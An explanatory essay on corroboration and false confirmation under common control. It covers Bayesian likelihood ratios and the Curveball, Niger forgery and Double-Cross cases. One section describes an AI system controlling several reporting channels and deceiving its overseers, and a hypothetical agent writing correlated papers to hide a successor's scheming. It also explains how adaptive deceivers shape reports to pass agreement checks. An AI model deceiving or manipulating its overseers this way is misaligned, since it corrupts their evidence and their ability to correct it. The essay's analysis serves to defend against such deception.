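# Independent corroboration when one adversary may control several channels

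## Why agreement between sources counts as evidence, and when it does not

Corroboration is the support that one report of a fact receives from another report of the same fact. Courts, newspapers and intelligence services depend on it because a single report is often too weak to act on, and a second one that agrees can be enough to decide the matter. How much the second report adds depends on where it came from. Two people who saw an accident from opposite sides of the street give a court stronger evidence than one witness and a friend who heard the story from that witness, even though both pairs give the same account. The second report is harder to assess when someone wants to mislead the listener, because a deceiver who knows that people look for a second source has a reason to supply one.

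The director of a water company must decide whether to raise the pressure in a main, which is safe only if a contractor has repaired a certain pump. She has an e-mail in which the contractor reports the repair, a green light for the pump on the control-room display, and a line in the weekly summary that her staff prepare. The three reports agree, but she cannot tell from them whether they are separate pieces of evidence or all repeat a single source.

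A channel is the whole path by which information about an event reaches a decision-maker, including every person and system that can alter it. The green light is the end of a channel that includes a sensor on the pump, wiring, software, and any technician who can override the reading. An upstream source is a person, document or system from which several channels draw their content. Suppose the technician set the light to green because he had read the contractor's e-mail, and an assistant wrote the summary from the same e-mail. The contractor is the upstream source of all three reports, and their agreement is called false confirmation, or circular reporting.

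Channels are independent when, given whether the claim is true, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Common control means that one party can set the messages that several channels carry. An out-of-band check uses a path that the suspected channels do not use and their controller cannot alter. For example, the director could send an employee to look at the pump.

### What makes witnesses independent

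Philosophers came to this question by studying coherence, or how well statements fit together, because some of them hold that beliefs are justified by fitting with other beliefs. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) starts with the example of a robbery. One dubious witness says John was at the scene, another says he has a gun, and a third says he moved a large sum into his bank account shortly afterwards. Most people who hear all three become fairly confident that John did it. But a well-made novel is coherent too, perhaps more so than reality, and it is usually not true. The fit between the statements is persuasive only because of something about the witnesses.

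Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe two ways in which witnesses can fail to be independent. In their murder story, one source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is weak evidence if the sources had a chance to confer, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two guessed the knife and the affair from it. On this account, independent sources learn what they report only by observing it themselves. The assistant who wrote the weekly summary from the contractor's e-mail fails this test without meaning to mislead anyone.

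Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2003, revised 2025), gives the standard condition in symbols. Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that $A$ is true. The reports are conditionally independent if

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

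If the condition holds, somebody who already knows whether the pump works learns nothing about the colour of the light from the e-mail. Honest reports can still agree, because a working pump produces both a truthful e-mail and a green light, and the director wants this kind of agreement. The condition rules out any further connection between the reports once we know whether the pump works. Against a deceiver, the equation for $\neg A$ matters most. It requires that when the claim is false, one false report does not make the next more likely, which fails when one adversary controls both channels.

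### How independent reports multiply

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the contractor would send his e-mail in 90% of cases in which he had repaired the pump and in 9% of cases in which he had not. The ratio is 10. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by such a ratio for each report:

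$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1,A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1,\neg A)}.$$

The last fraction measures how much the second report adds to the evidence. If the reports are conditionally independent, it reduces to the second report's own likelihood ratio, so two sources with ratios of 10 give a combined ratio of 100, and three give 1,000. If the director began with odds of 1 to 10 that the pump was ready, one report brings her to even odds, two to 10 to 1 (91%) and three to 100 to 1 (99%). In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann (2004) derive the general formula for $n$ equally reliable witnesses who agree. With a prior probability $a$, the probability after their reports is $a / (a + (1-a)x^n)$, where $x$ is the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate, the inverse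 of the likelihood ratio. Each additional witness multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by $x$.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have arrived whether or not the claim was true, so the last fraction is 1. The director is still at even odds after reading the summary. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that vote on an answer, likewise counts any number of perfectly correlated votes as one.

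Because the ratios multiply, if each witness alone has a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence, any number of such witnesses who are conditionally independent also have a combined ratio of 1, and their agreement provides no evidence either. Philosophers argued over this for years. Olsson proved it against the view that agreement can create credibility from scratch. Michael Huemer had made a similar argument earlier, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he notes that it requires conditional independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks a weaker condition is closer to what people mean by independence. Under that condition, given the first report, the second must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the last fraction in the formula must be above 1.

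That is a good test of whether a second report is worth having. It does not justify multiplying 10 by 10, because a half-copied report can pass it with a ratio of 1.5. The director needs the stricter condition to quantify the evidence from three green lights.

### The ceiling that common control sets

C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 book began much of this literature, explained why agreement between individually weak witnesses can be strong evidence. A false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so two who err separately will hardly ever tell the same one. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He was writing about witnesses who speak independently. If one deceiver controls them, they will agree whether or not the story is true, down to any detail the deceiver chooses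 to repeat.

A short calculation shows how much this costs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a channel asserts the claim by ordinary error when it is false, and suppose that these errors are independent. Let $q$ be the chance that, when the claim is false, an adversary controls every channel and uses that control to assert it. The chance that $k$ channels all assert the falsehood is then

$$q + (1-q)\,\varepsilon^k.$$

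Suppose each of three channels has a chance $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of making a false report. If their errors are independent and there is no adversary, the chance of three false reports is $0.05^3$, or 0.000125. If there is also a chance $q = 0.01$ that an adversary controls all three channels and makes them report falsely, the total rises to about 0.0101, some 80 times as high. Nearly all of that total comes from the adversary. If true claims are always reported, the likelihood ratio is one divided by the chance of three false reports.

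| Agreeing channels | Chance of a unanimous falsehood, q ignored | The same with q = 0.01 | Likelihood ratio, q ignored | The same with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 | 8,000 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.0100 | 160,000 | 99.9 |

The ratio never exceeds $1/q$, here 100, however many channels the director adds. If she starts at odds of 1 to 10, she can never get past 10 to 1. If she needs 99 to 1 before she raises the pressure, she has to bring $q$ down to about one in a thousand, and more reports over the same paths will not do that.

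An employee who drives out to the pump provides much stronger evidence. Suppose he too would wrongly report a repair one time in twenty, and the adversary cannot reach him. His report multiplies the ratio by 20, from 99 to nearly 2,000, whereas one more channel under the same control would have raised it only to 99.9. He is no more accurate than the green light, but his report is worth more because it is a protected channel, meaning there is specific reason to believe the adversary cannot alter it. If the adversary might have bribed him as well, the ratio again has a ceiling, now set by the chance that the adversary controls every channel, including his.

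The formula is deliberately crude. It leaves out the case where an adversary controls two channels out of three and needs the third to err by itself. It also treats $q$ as a known number, when in practice it is a judgement about an adversary's motives and access. An adversary may need to control fewer points than there are channels, since a small set of points, called a cut set, can be enough to falsify them all.

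An expression of the same form appears in cryptography, with a hardware fault in place of the adversary. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines the Rabin-Miller test, which computers use to check that a large number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four, so $k$ rounds should reduce the error to $4^{-k}$, and designers aim for $2^{-128}$. But a cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program in memory so that it passes every number. The paper estimates the probability of this over a month, $p_f$, at about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$. The true error is therefore $4^{-k}(1-p_f) + p_f$, which stays above $p_f$ for any number of rounds and exceeds the designers' target by a factor of more than $2^{80}$. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors reduces the true error by lowering $p_f$.

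### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the table above, extra agreement at worst adds nothing. Gunn and colleagues show that it can also weaken the case, most clearly in a police identity parade. A witness looks at six people, one of whom is the suspect. They assume, based on earlier eyewitness experiments, that in a fair parade a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police steer the witness, and that in a biased parade each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

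If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, then under these assumptions the probability of guilt rises to 79% after one identification, 91% after two and 94% after three. A fourth lowers it to 92%. It falls to 59% after ten unanimous witnesses and 52% after thirteen, close to the initial 50%. When 1% of parades are biased, the probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

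The reason is that honest witnesses often fail. In a fair parade, they miss a guilty man nearly half the time, so thirteen identifications in a row would be very unlikely even if he were guilty. In a biased parade, such runs are fairly common. A long unanimous run is therefore evidence that the parade was biased, and a biased parade carries no information about guilt. The calculation for the director's channels gave a different result only because it assumed that true claims are always reported. In practice, displays drop out and contractors forget to write. If her channels normally miss a finished repair now and then, perfect agreement across twenty of them should make her suspect that they have been compromised.

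Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them condemned. In a simple model of such a court, this rule substantially reduces false convictions, but they warn that the exact curves are unlikely to be right, since judges who talk to one another do not vote independently. Treating excessive agreement as a warning catches careless deceivers and faults such as a badly run identity parade. It can fail against an adaptive adversary, one who knows the checking rule and shapes the deception to satisfy it. Such an adversary can bribe a judge to dissent, or let one channel in five report a small delay, so that the investigator sees as much disagreement as he expects.

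### Accidental dependence and deliberate control

Most dependence between sources is unintentional. In 2008 a student added an invented name for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to an article in an online encyclopedia, and within two years several British newspapers had printed it. A reader who compared the newspapers would have found reputable sources in agreement, although no one had set out to corroborate a falsehood.

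Dependence of this kind comes in degrees. François Claveau, discussing Bovens and Hartmann's idea of varied evidence, describes pieces of evidence as varied to the extent that they do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. His example is the ICARUS experiment, which was in a position to test the claim of faster-than-light neutrinos with evidence only partly independent of the OPERA experiment. There is arithmetic for the degrees as well. If the errors of $n$ voters have a pairwise correlation $\gamma$, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that their vote is about as steady as that of

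$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. The same paper proves that as voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the chance that their shared circumstances leave each of them more often wrong than right. Put an adversary who falsifies every vote in the place of those circumstances, and this floor is $q$.

When dependence is accidental, an investigator can estimate the correlation from past records, for example by checking how often the display and the e-mail were wrong together across a few hundred old repairs. This method fails against deliberate common control, because the adversary chooses when to use that control. He may leave every channel accurate for years, then falsify all of them on the day that matters. Until then, the record looks like that of independent, reliable sources. A long run of accurate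 reports lowers the estimate of $\varepsilon$, but it lowers $q$ only to the extent that an adversary would have had a reason to strike sooner.

Accidental error and deliberate deception also differ in which falsehoods they produce. Accidental errors are scattered, and most concern matters that don't affect any decision. A deceiver chooses to falsify the claim that the decision depends on, and picks details that will make the falsehood convincing. Bovens and Hartmann remark in a footnote that a source known to lie every time is very reliable, because the listener can simply reverse its reports. A deceiver succeeds only while the victim cannot tell a controlled channel from a free one, and so has good reason to keep the controlled channels truthful about everything else.

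### When the suspected party is an AI system

Suppose the water company now has one AI system sort the contractor's mail, write the weekly summary and decide what appears on the control-room display. The reports may become better written and more accurate, with a lower $\varepsilon$, but $q$ has changed for all of them at once.

If three employees handled the three channels, and each independently had a 1% chance of deceiving the director about the pump, three agreeing reports would still carry a likelihood ratio of about 4,700 at the ordinary error rate of 0.05, because all three employees would have to lie or make a mistake to mislead her completely. If one system with the same 1% chance of deception handles all three channels, the ratio is 99. The system is no more dishonest than any of the employees, but a single decision to deceive now affects every report she reads. A company can create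 this situation gradually, giving the system access to the mailbox one month and to the display the next, without anyone asking how this changes the value of a second source.

An AI-written summary can mislead its readers without any intent to do so. *POIROT* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that had to identify which component had made a larger system fail. When the agents first read a shared summary of one another's suspicions, unanimity rose in all nine configurations. In one of the systems under test, sharing the summary made the result worse in 49 to 50% of the cases and better in none, because the agents drifted towards the component that the summary mentioned most often. The agents had accidentally become dependent on the summary as an upstream source. An AI system that was trying to mislead them could exploit the same dependence by writing the summary.

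Adding a second AI model to read the same material is a weak remedy, because a fault in that material can mislead both models. Models also share errors. When two are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a study cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approve an action when two of them agree, and planted a fault in their shared evidence. The reviewers approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of runs. Giving them different model labels reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate paths to the evidence reduced it to 6.72%. Separate paths also raised disagreement between reviewers from 25.8% to 90.8%, which made the fault visible. The simulation's programmers decided how faults would spread, so the figures illustrate the effect of shared evidence more than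 they measure what happens in any real office. They still support focusing on where reviewers get their evidence.

The same care applies when people decide whether to trust AI systems using research those systems produced. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The uncertainty in the ten papers is correlated, and if the agent has some reason to protect its successor, that could have shaped all of them. A reader who multiplies the ten likelihood ratios as if they were independent will therefore be too confident that the successor is not scheming.

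The director's remedy is still the employee at the pump, or a phone call to an engineer on the site. She should take the engineer's number from her own notebook, because if she takes it from an e-mail that the system delivered, the system may have chosen who will answer.

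## One informant behind several reports on Iraq's weapons

All three of the water director's reports came from one contractor's e-mail. US intelligence agencies were in a similar position in October 2002. They held about a hundred reports that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories, and nearly all came from one man, who had invented the story. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The fullest public account of the case is in the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), mainly in its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*.

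### How one man's story spread

The informant was an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, whom the television programme *60 Minutes* identified in 2007 as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that he arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He then told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had made its biological weapons production mobile to hide it from inspectors. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

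The BND would not let American officers question Curveball, and said that he refused to speak to them. Instead it passed its notes to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated them to the other US agencies. Curveball had spoken in Arabic and English. The BND translated his words into German, and the Americans translated the German back into English.

Nobody on this path took responsibility for checking Curveball. A DIA official told the commission that his service was just a "conduit" and that the analysts who read the reports had to decide whether to believe them. The CIA's weapons analysts could judge whether the described equipment would work and whether the story was consistent, but they could not tell from the reports whether Curveball had ever been near such equipment.

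Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated 95 reports from Curveball. CIA analysts obtained five more at meetings with foreign officials and circulated them through the CIA, so his claims reached readers from two American services. A long series of reports can show that a source tells his story consistently, but a practised liar can do that too. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that an asylum seeker would invent such a programme at one in five. Even if Curveball would certainly have reported a real programme, his word would have had a likelihood ratio of only 5. All 95 reports together would have had the same ratio, unless the later ones contained something the analysts could check elsewhere.

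The agencies' language nevertheless grew firmer. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm production. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement for policymakers, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed its information about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness's account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Curveball was the main source for Powell's illustrations of mobile laboratories and for the fatal accident he described.

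The commission noticed the same effect in the president's daily briefings, where frequent items on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source.

Curveball also escaped scrutiny because officials believed they had other sources. In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative. By Drumheller's account, the German called Curveball "crazy" and said he might be a fabricator. Drumheller passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other reporting on the mobile factories. He later said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". According to the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director in 2002, the German later denied using the word "fabricator". Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, deny that anyone warned them before the war. The commission could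 not establish exactly how far the doubts had spread, but it found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed them to Powell.

### The sources that seemed to agree with him

At the time of the estimate, analysts thought that three other people had corroborated Curveball. Each had supplied a single report about mobile facilities.

One was another asylum seeker, whose report the DIA circulated in June 2001. Powell described him as a civil engineer in a position to know. In October 2003 he took back his story, saying that the site in question had no equipment for producing biological weapons and that he knew of no production anywhere else. CIA analysts asked why he had changed his account, but the DIA never told them and never withdrew the original report. The commission gives no sign that he had copied Curveball, so his report may well have been independent, but it was false. The Iraq Survey Group,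 which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence of a mobile programme.

Another was an Iraqi major brought to the DIA by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after his first interviews, in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service both judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice to that effect. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts could avoid the report only if they remembered the warning and recognised the source. By July his claim was back in use. The October estimate cited it from an article in *Vanity Fair*, which had quoted him as an unnamed defector.

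A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings where Powell's team checked the speech. He did not realise that one of the claims came from the major, and Powell used the claim.

The major's report was false, but nobody has shown that it depended on Curveball's. CIA investigators looked for signs that the exile group had coached Curveball and found none. In his argument about agreeing witnesses, C. I. Lewis assumed that liars choose from a very large number of stories. That assumption fits this case poorly, because exiles who wanted Western attention could guess what Western officials feared and so had far fewer stories to choose from. UN inspectors had already found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation", and one CIA officer suspected that some of Curveball's knowledge came from published material. Two liars could therefore agree that Iraq had mobile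 laboratories without ever having met. Agreement on an odd detail that neither could have guessed would have been stronger evidence.

The remaining informant, whom the commission calls the fourth source, reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. In December 2002 a CIA analyst relied on him when she defended Curveball at a tense internal meeting. The CIA later discovered that the information had come from someone else, whom the foreign service that passed it on refused to name. We therefore cannot tell whether the report was independent of Curveball, because the unnamed person could have been a separate witness or could have heard the story from someone who had spoken to him.

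The December meeting produced a memorandum that listed further support for Curveball's account, but little of it could distinguish a true story from a false one. American contractors had built his design and found that it worked, which showed only that he understood the engineering. Technical intelligence confirmed that buildings stood where he had placed them, but they would have been there whether or not anyone was making weapons inside. The CIA group chief who opposed using him made much the same objection at the meeting. The memorandum also recorded that several foreign services had judged him credible in 2001. Their judgments were not independent, because they were all assessing the same man's account, much as the reviewers in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* shared one faulty body of evidence.

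After the invasion, Coalition forces found two trailers that looked as if they might be the mobile factories Curveball had described. Officials showed him photographs, and he identified components like those in his reports. The trailers were supposed to test those reports, so his identification was not independent confirmation. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been made to generate hydrogen.

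Belief in Curveball also affected judgements on subjects he had never discussed. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports pushed them the other way, because a country that hid biological weapons would probably hide chemical ones too. A policymaker who saw high confidence in both judgements might have thought that each supported the other, although the chemical judgement rested partly on the biological one.

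### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Satellite images provided evidence that did not pass through Curveball or anyone who had spoken to him. He said that trailers went in and out of buildings at Djerf al-Naddaf, a site near Baghdad where he claimed to have worked, and in 2001 he made a model of the site and drew detailed sketches. The images showed a wall across the path the trailers would have taken. Two foreign services pointed this out, also in 2001.

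The satellite images were an independent check on Curveball's account because he could not alter them. The analysts worried instead about deception by Iraq, which had misled them before the 1991 war about the size of its nuclear programme. They speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the images, and they set aside the discrepancy with Curveball's account. They had some reason to think the wall was temporary, because information from 1998 showed that Iraqis had broken part of it and then rebuilt it.

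The wall is worthless as evidence if an analyst would expect to see it whether Iraq is hiding the trailers or the trailers do not exist. The analysts treated other failed searches in the same way. When imagery did not show the mobile equipment that the asylum seeker from 2001 had reported, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it from satellites. A deceptive government might do that, but the assumption meant that no observation could have counted against the informants. Concealment also did not explain why a man who claimed to have worked at the site had left the wall out of his model. According to the imagery, the wall dated from May 1997, before the accident he said he had seen.

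UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech and the month before the invasion. They found that the wall was permanent and found nothing to support Curveball's account. According to the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, another biological team inspected the state seed company at the site near the end of February. The inspectors had also taken more than 100 biological samples across Iraq. In a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Clean samples could not rule out mobile laboratories, but the wall was more damaging to Curveball's account because it contradicted a specific claim about the site.

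After the invasion, investigators checked Curveball's account against sources he could not influence. His former supervisors said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began. The supposed designers of the mobile factories did not know who he was. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein, though the CIA had earlier suspected that he wanted permanent asylum. He controlled the content of about a hundred reports but not the other informants, unlike the British officers who ran a whole network of German agents in the Second World War.

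### The uranium papers from Niger

The 2002 estimate also included a claim that began with a forged document. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports on an alleged sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of papers about the same agreement. Someone who had both could easily have thought that the papers corroborated the reports.

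The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the papers that same month, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until several months later. Meanwhile, the CIA kept answering policymakers' questions using the earlier reports, without mentioning the doubts. When the IAEA received copies from the United States, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. They contained forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

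The CIA then looked again at the report with the verbatim text and found that it contained the same errors as the papers. Two honest accounts of an agreement will share its true details but are unlikely to contain the same mistakes. The shared errors showed that the foreign service's report and the journalist's package came from the same source, although they had reached Washington by different routes and months apart. In 2005 the FBI was still trying to find out who had forged the papers and why.

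In his State of the Union address of January 2003, President Bush attributed the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa to the British government, which made it sound like a second government's finding. It may have been one, since British officials said they had other intelligence, and Lord Butler's inquiry accepted this in 2004. But ordinary listeners could not tell whether the British statement was separate evidence or was based on the same forged documents.

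Even after the forgery was discovered, the DIA told the Pentagon that other information corroborated the deal, citing two reports. The first came from Joseph Wilson, a former US ambassador who had been to Niger and spoken to its former prime minister. The former prime minister knew of no such contract, though he thought an Iraqi delegation in 1999 had wanted to discuss uranium. The second report placed uranium for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin, but an American officer had already looked inside and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton.

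The commission warned that allied services share reports but usually conceal who supplied them, so several services can rely on the same person without knowing it and treat each other's agreement as support. It considered this sharing one reason why Western services had seemed so united about Iraq. Only the original informant has to lie for this to happen. Each service may describe its own evidence honestly, and the false confirmation appears only when a reader combines their reports.

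### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence officers have long tried to judge a source separately from each report he gives. A common method is the Admiralty code, which uses a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the information. In the US Army's 2006 manual for human intelligence collectors, the letters run from A for a reliable source to E for an unreliable one, with F for a source whose reliability cannot be judged. The numbers run from 1 for confirmed information to 5 for improbable information, with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. The two grades can differ widely, as when a known liar supplies a well-supported report or a trusted agent supplies a doubtful one.

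Information is rated 1 only if it is logical, agrees with what is otherwise known and is confirmed by other independent sources. A second report from Curveball should therefore never have raised the first to a 1. The asylum seeker and the major might have seemed to provide independent confirmation. The code includes no method for establishing that sources are independent, and an officer who sees different names may assume they are.

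Curveball would have been graded F as a source, since nobody on the American side had been able to vet him, but the 2002 estimate described him as an Iraqi defector "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. The commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would take this as a judgement of the man. The phrase merged the grades for the source and his information, so the more favourable grade for the information hid the F.

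Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, now set rules for such documents. Directive 203, on analytic standards, was reissued in January 2015 and received a technical amendment in December 2022. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption. It suggests they consider factors such as a source's access, motivation and possible bias, and the possibility of deception. Directive 206, also reissued in January 2015, requires analytic products to cite the reporting behind them and describe the sources. It also provides for a short summary of the sources as a whole, which Directive 203 strongly encourages analysts to use to show which sources matter most to the main judgements.

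A summary of that kind in 2002 would have had to rank Curveball well ahead of the others. It might not have revealed that the fourth source was passing on someone else's information. Directive 203 does not include shared origin among the factors it lists as examples, and neither directive separately requires analysts to check whether two cited reports share an origin. Analysts may check this as part of judging credibility, and the citations make it easier, but they can trace a report only as far back as the agency that supplied it is willing to reveal.

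### Secrecy about sources

Intelligence officers have a serious objection to tracing reports to their sources. An informant can die if too many people know who he is, and the more an agency says about where a report came from, the easier he is to identify. In February 2003 CIA officers warned that if Curveball were exposed, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. Foreign services may also stop sharing information if they expect Washington to leak it. The commission accepted that fear of leaks had led foreign services to refuse to identify the person behind the fourth source's report and the source of the supposed corroboration for the Niger deal.

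The commission recommended sharing more information about sources, but selectively. Analysts reading CIA reports often could not tell whether a series came from one person or several, and the commission insisted that they must be able to distinguish corroboration from repetition. A stable code for each source would make this possible within one agency without revealing names, although it would not show that two agencies had recruited the same person. The CIA introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004. Under new rules for national estimates, the agency that collected a report also had to review the reliability of its source, which brought people with secret knowledge of the source into the same process as the analysts.

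The commission was less hopeful about foreign services and expected little improvement until the problem of leaks was solved. It also saw that disclosure would not be enough, because CIA operations officers had told the analysts about several of their worries over Curveball and the analysts had still believed him.

It still thought that US leaders should have pressed harder for an interview, even if this damaged relations with an ally. Pressing harder would have strained those relations. When the head of the German service finally agreed to an interview in December 2003, several of his senior officers threatened to resign. The CIA met Curveball the following March and asked him about the wall, which he could not explain. It formally withdrew his reports by the end of May.

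## The German spy network in Britain that the British controlled

Unlike Curveball, British officers in the Second World War could make separate informants agree, because they controlled nearly every German spy in Britain. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman was an Oxford historian who worked for MI5, Britain's security service, during the war and ran the committee that approved the spies' messages. He wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report.

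Masterman's claim covers the period from the fall of France in 1940 to the return of British armies there in 1944. Early in 1940 a German could still visit England to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. After June, travellers could enter legally only through Sweden or Portugal, so they were much easier to screen. The claim is also limited to spies. Masterman lists five other sources of German information about Britain: aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and pre-war knowledge updated from newspapers. A German analyst who doubted a spy therefore had other sources to consult.

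### From capture to trusted agent

One of the first double agents was Arthur Owens, code-named Snow. According to HistoryNet, he confessed under interrogation and agreed to work for the British to save himself. The British gave him back his German transmitter in his prison cell, and he used it to contact Hamburg. Soon the Abwehr, German military intelligence, was sending him orders and lists of questions.

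The British then gained control of more agents through the Abwehr's own connections. New spies often arrived with the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always already working for MI5. One captured spy revealed when a colleague would land by parachute, and the British arrested that man too and ran him as the double agent Tate.

Each double agent had a case officer who knew every detail of his supposed life. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and looked around as cautiously as a real spy would, so his report contained only what a real spy could have seen.

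No message could go to the Germans without written approval. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee (the Roman numeral XX is a double cross) met every week to weigh the harm a true detail might do against the later usefulness of the agent who sent it. The committee also compared the agents' reports to avoid both glaring contradictions on facts the Germans could easily check and too close a resemblance. The variety would have reassured an analyst who found perfect agreement suspicious.

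Building an agent's reputation took months and often years, and it required a lot of true information. This information did the British the least harm when it arrived late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, the agent Garbo wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the letter was postmarked well before the landings but reached the Germans too late to be useful. They replied that his last reports had been "magnificent".

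The British could also see how the Germans received their messages, because they were intercepting and decrypting the Abwehr's radio traffic. Masterman, writing while the codebreaking was still secret, calls this traffic "secret sources". From it the British could tell whether a report had gone on to Berlin, whether anyone there believed it, and whether the Germans had preferred a rival report. The questions the Germans asked gave further clues, as did their payments. They paid about £85,000 to maintain the network, and the sums they offered an agent were a rough guide to how far they trusted him.

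This feedback gave the deceivers a large advantage over the Abwehr, which had no comparable view of MI5. The British could repeat the methods that worked and drop those that failed, so over time their reports became better suited to German tests, even when the British did not know exactly what the tests were.

### Garbo and the invented army

Garbo was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism. Most double agents had worked for Germany first, but according to the National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, he had set himself up on his own. The British turned down his offer of services three times in 1941. He then persuaded the Germans to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports using a guidebook and library magazines. One report mentioned men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, and the Germans apparently saw nothing odd in it.

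In 1942 Pujol came to London, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, expanded his imaginary network to 27 or 28 sub-agents (MI5 gives both figures). They included a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and a group of Welsh fascists in Swansea. The two men wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. According to Britain's official history of wartime intelligence, which MI5 cites, the Germans in Spain received so much from Pujol that they made no further attempt to get spies into Britain. His reports therefore also kept out independent spies who might have contradicted them.

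By 1944 the Allies were ready to use this reputation. They planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack near Calais, and to keep expecting it after the landings began. So they invented the First United States Army Group, a force in south-east England that combined some real troops with many imaginary divisions. Each double agent reported different signs of Allied intentions, chosen to fit the life MI5 had given that agent.

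| Agent | Apparent source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Garbo | His network of sub-agents | The army group was still in England after the landings |
| Tate | A railway clerk in Kent | The trains that would carry the army group to its ports |
| Treasure | Weekends in Bristol | Hardly any troop movements in the south-west |
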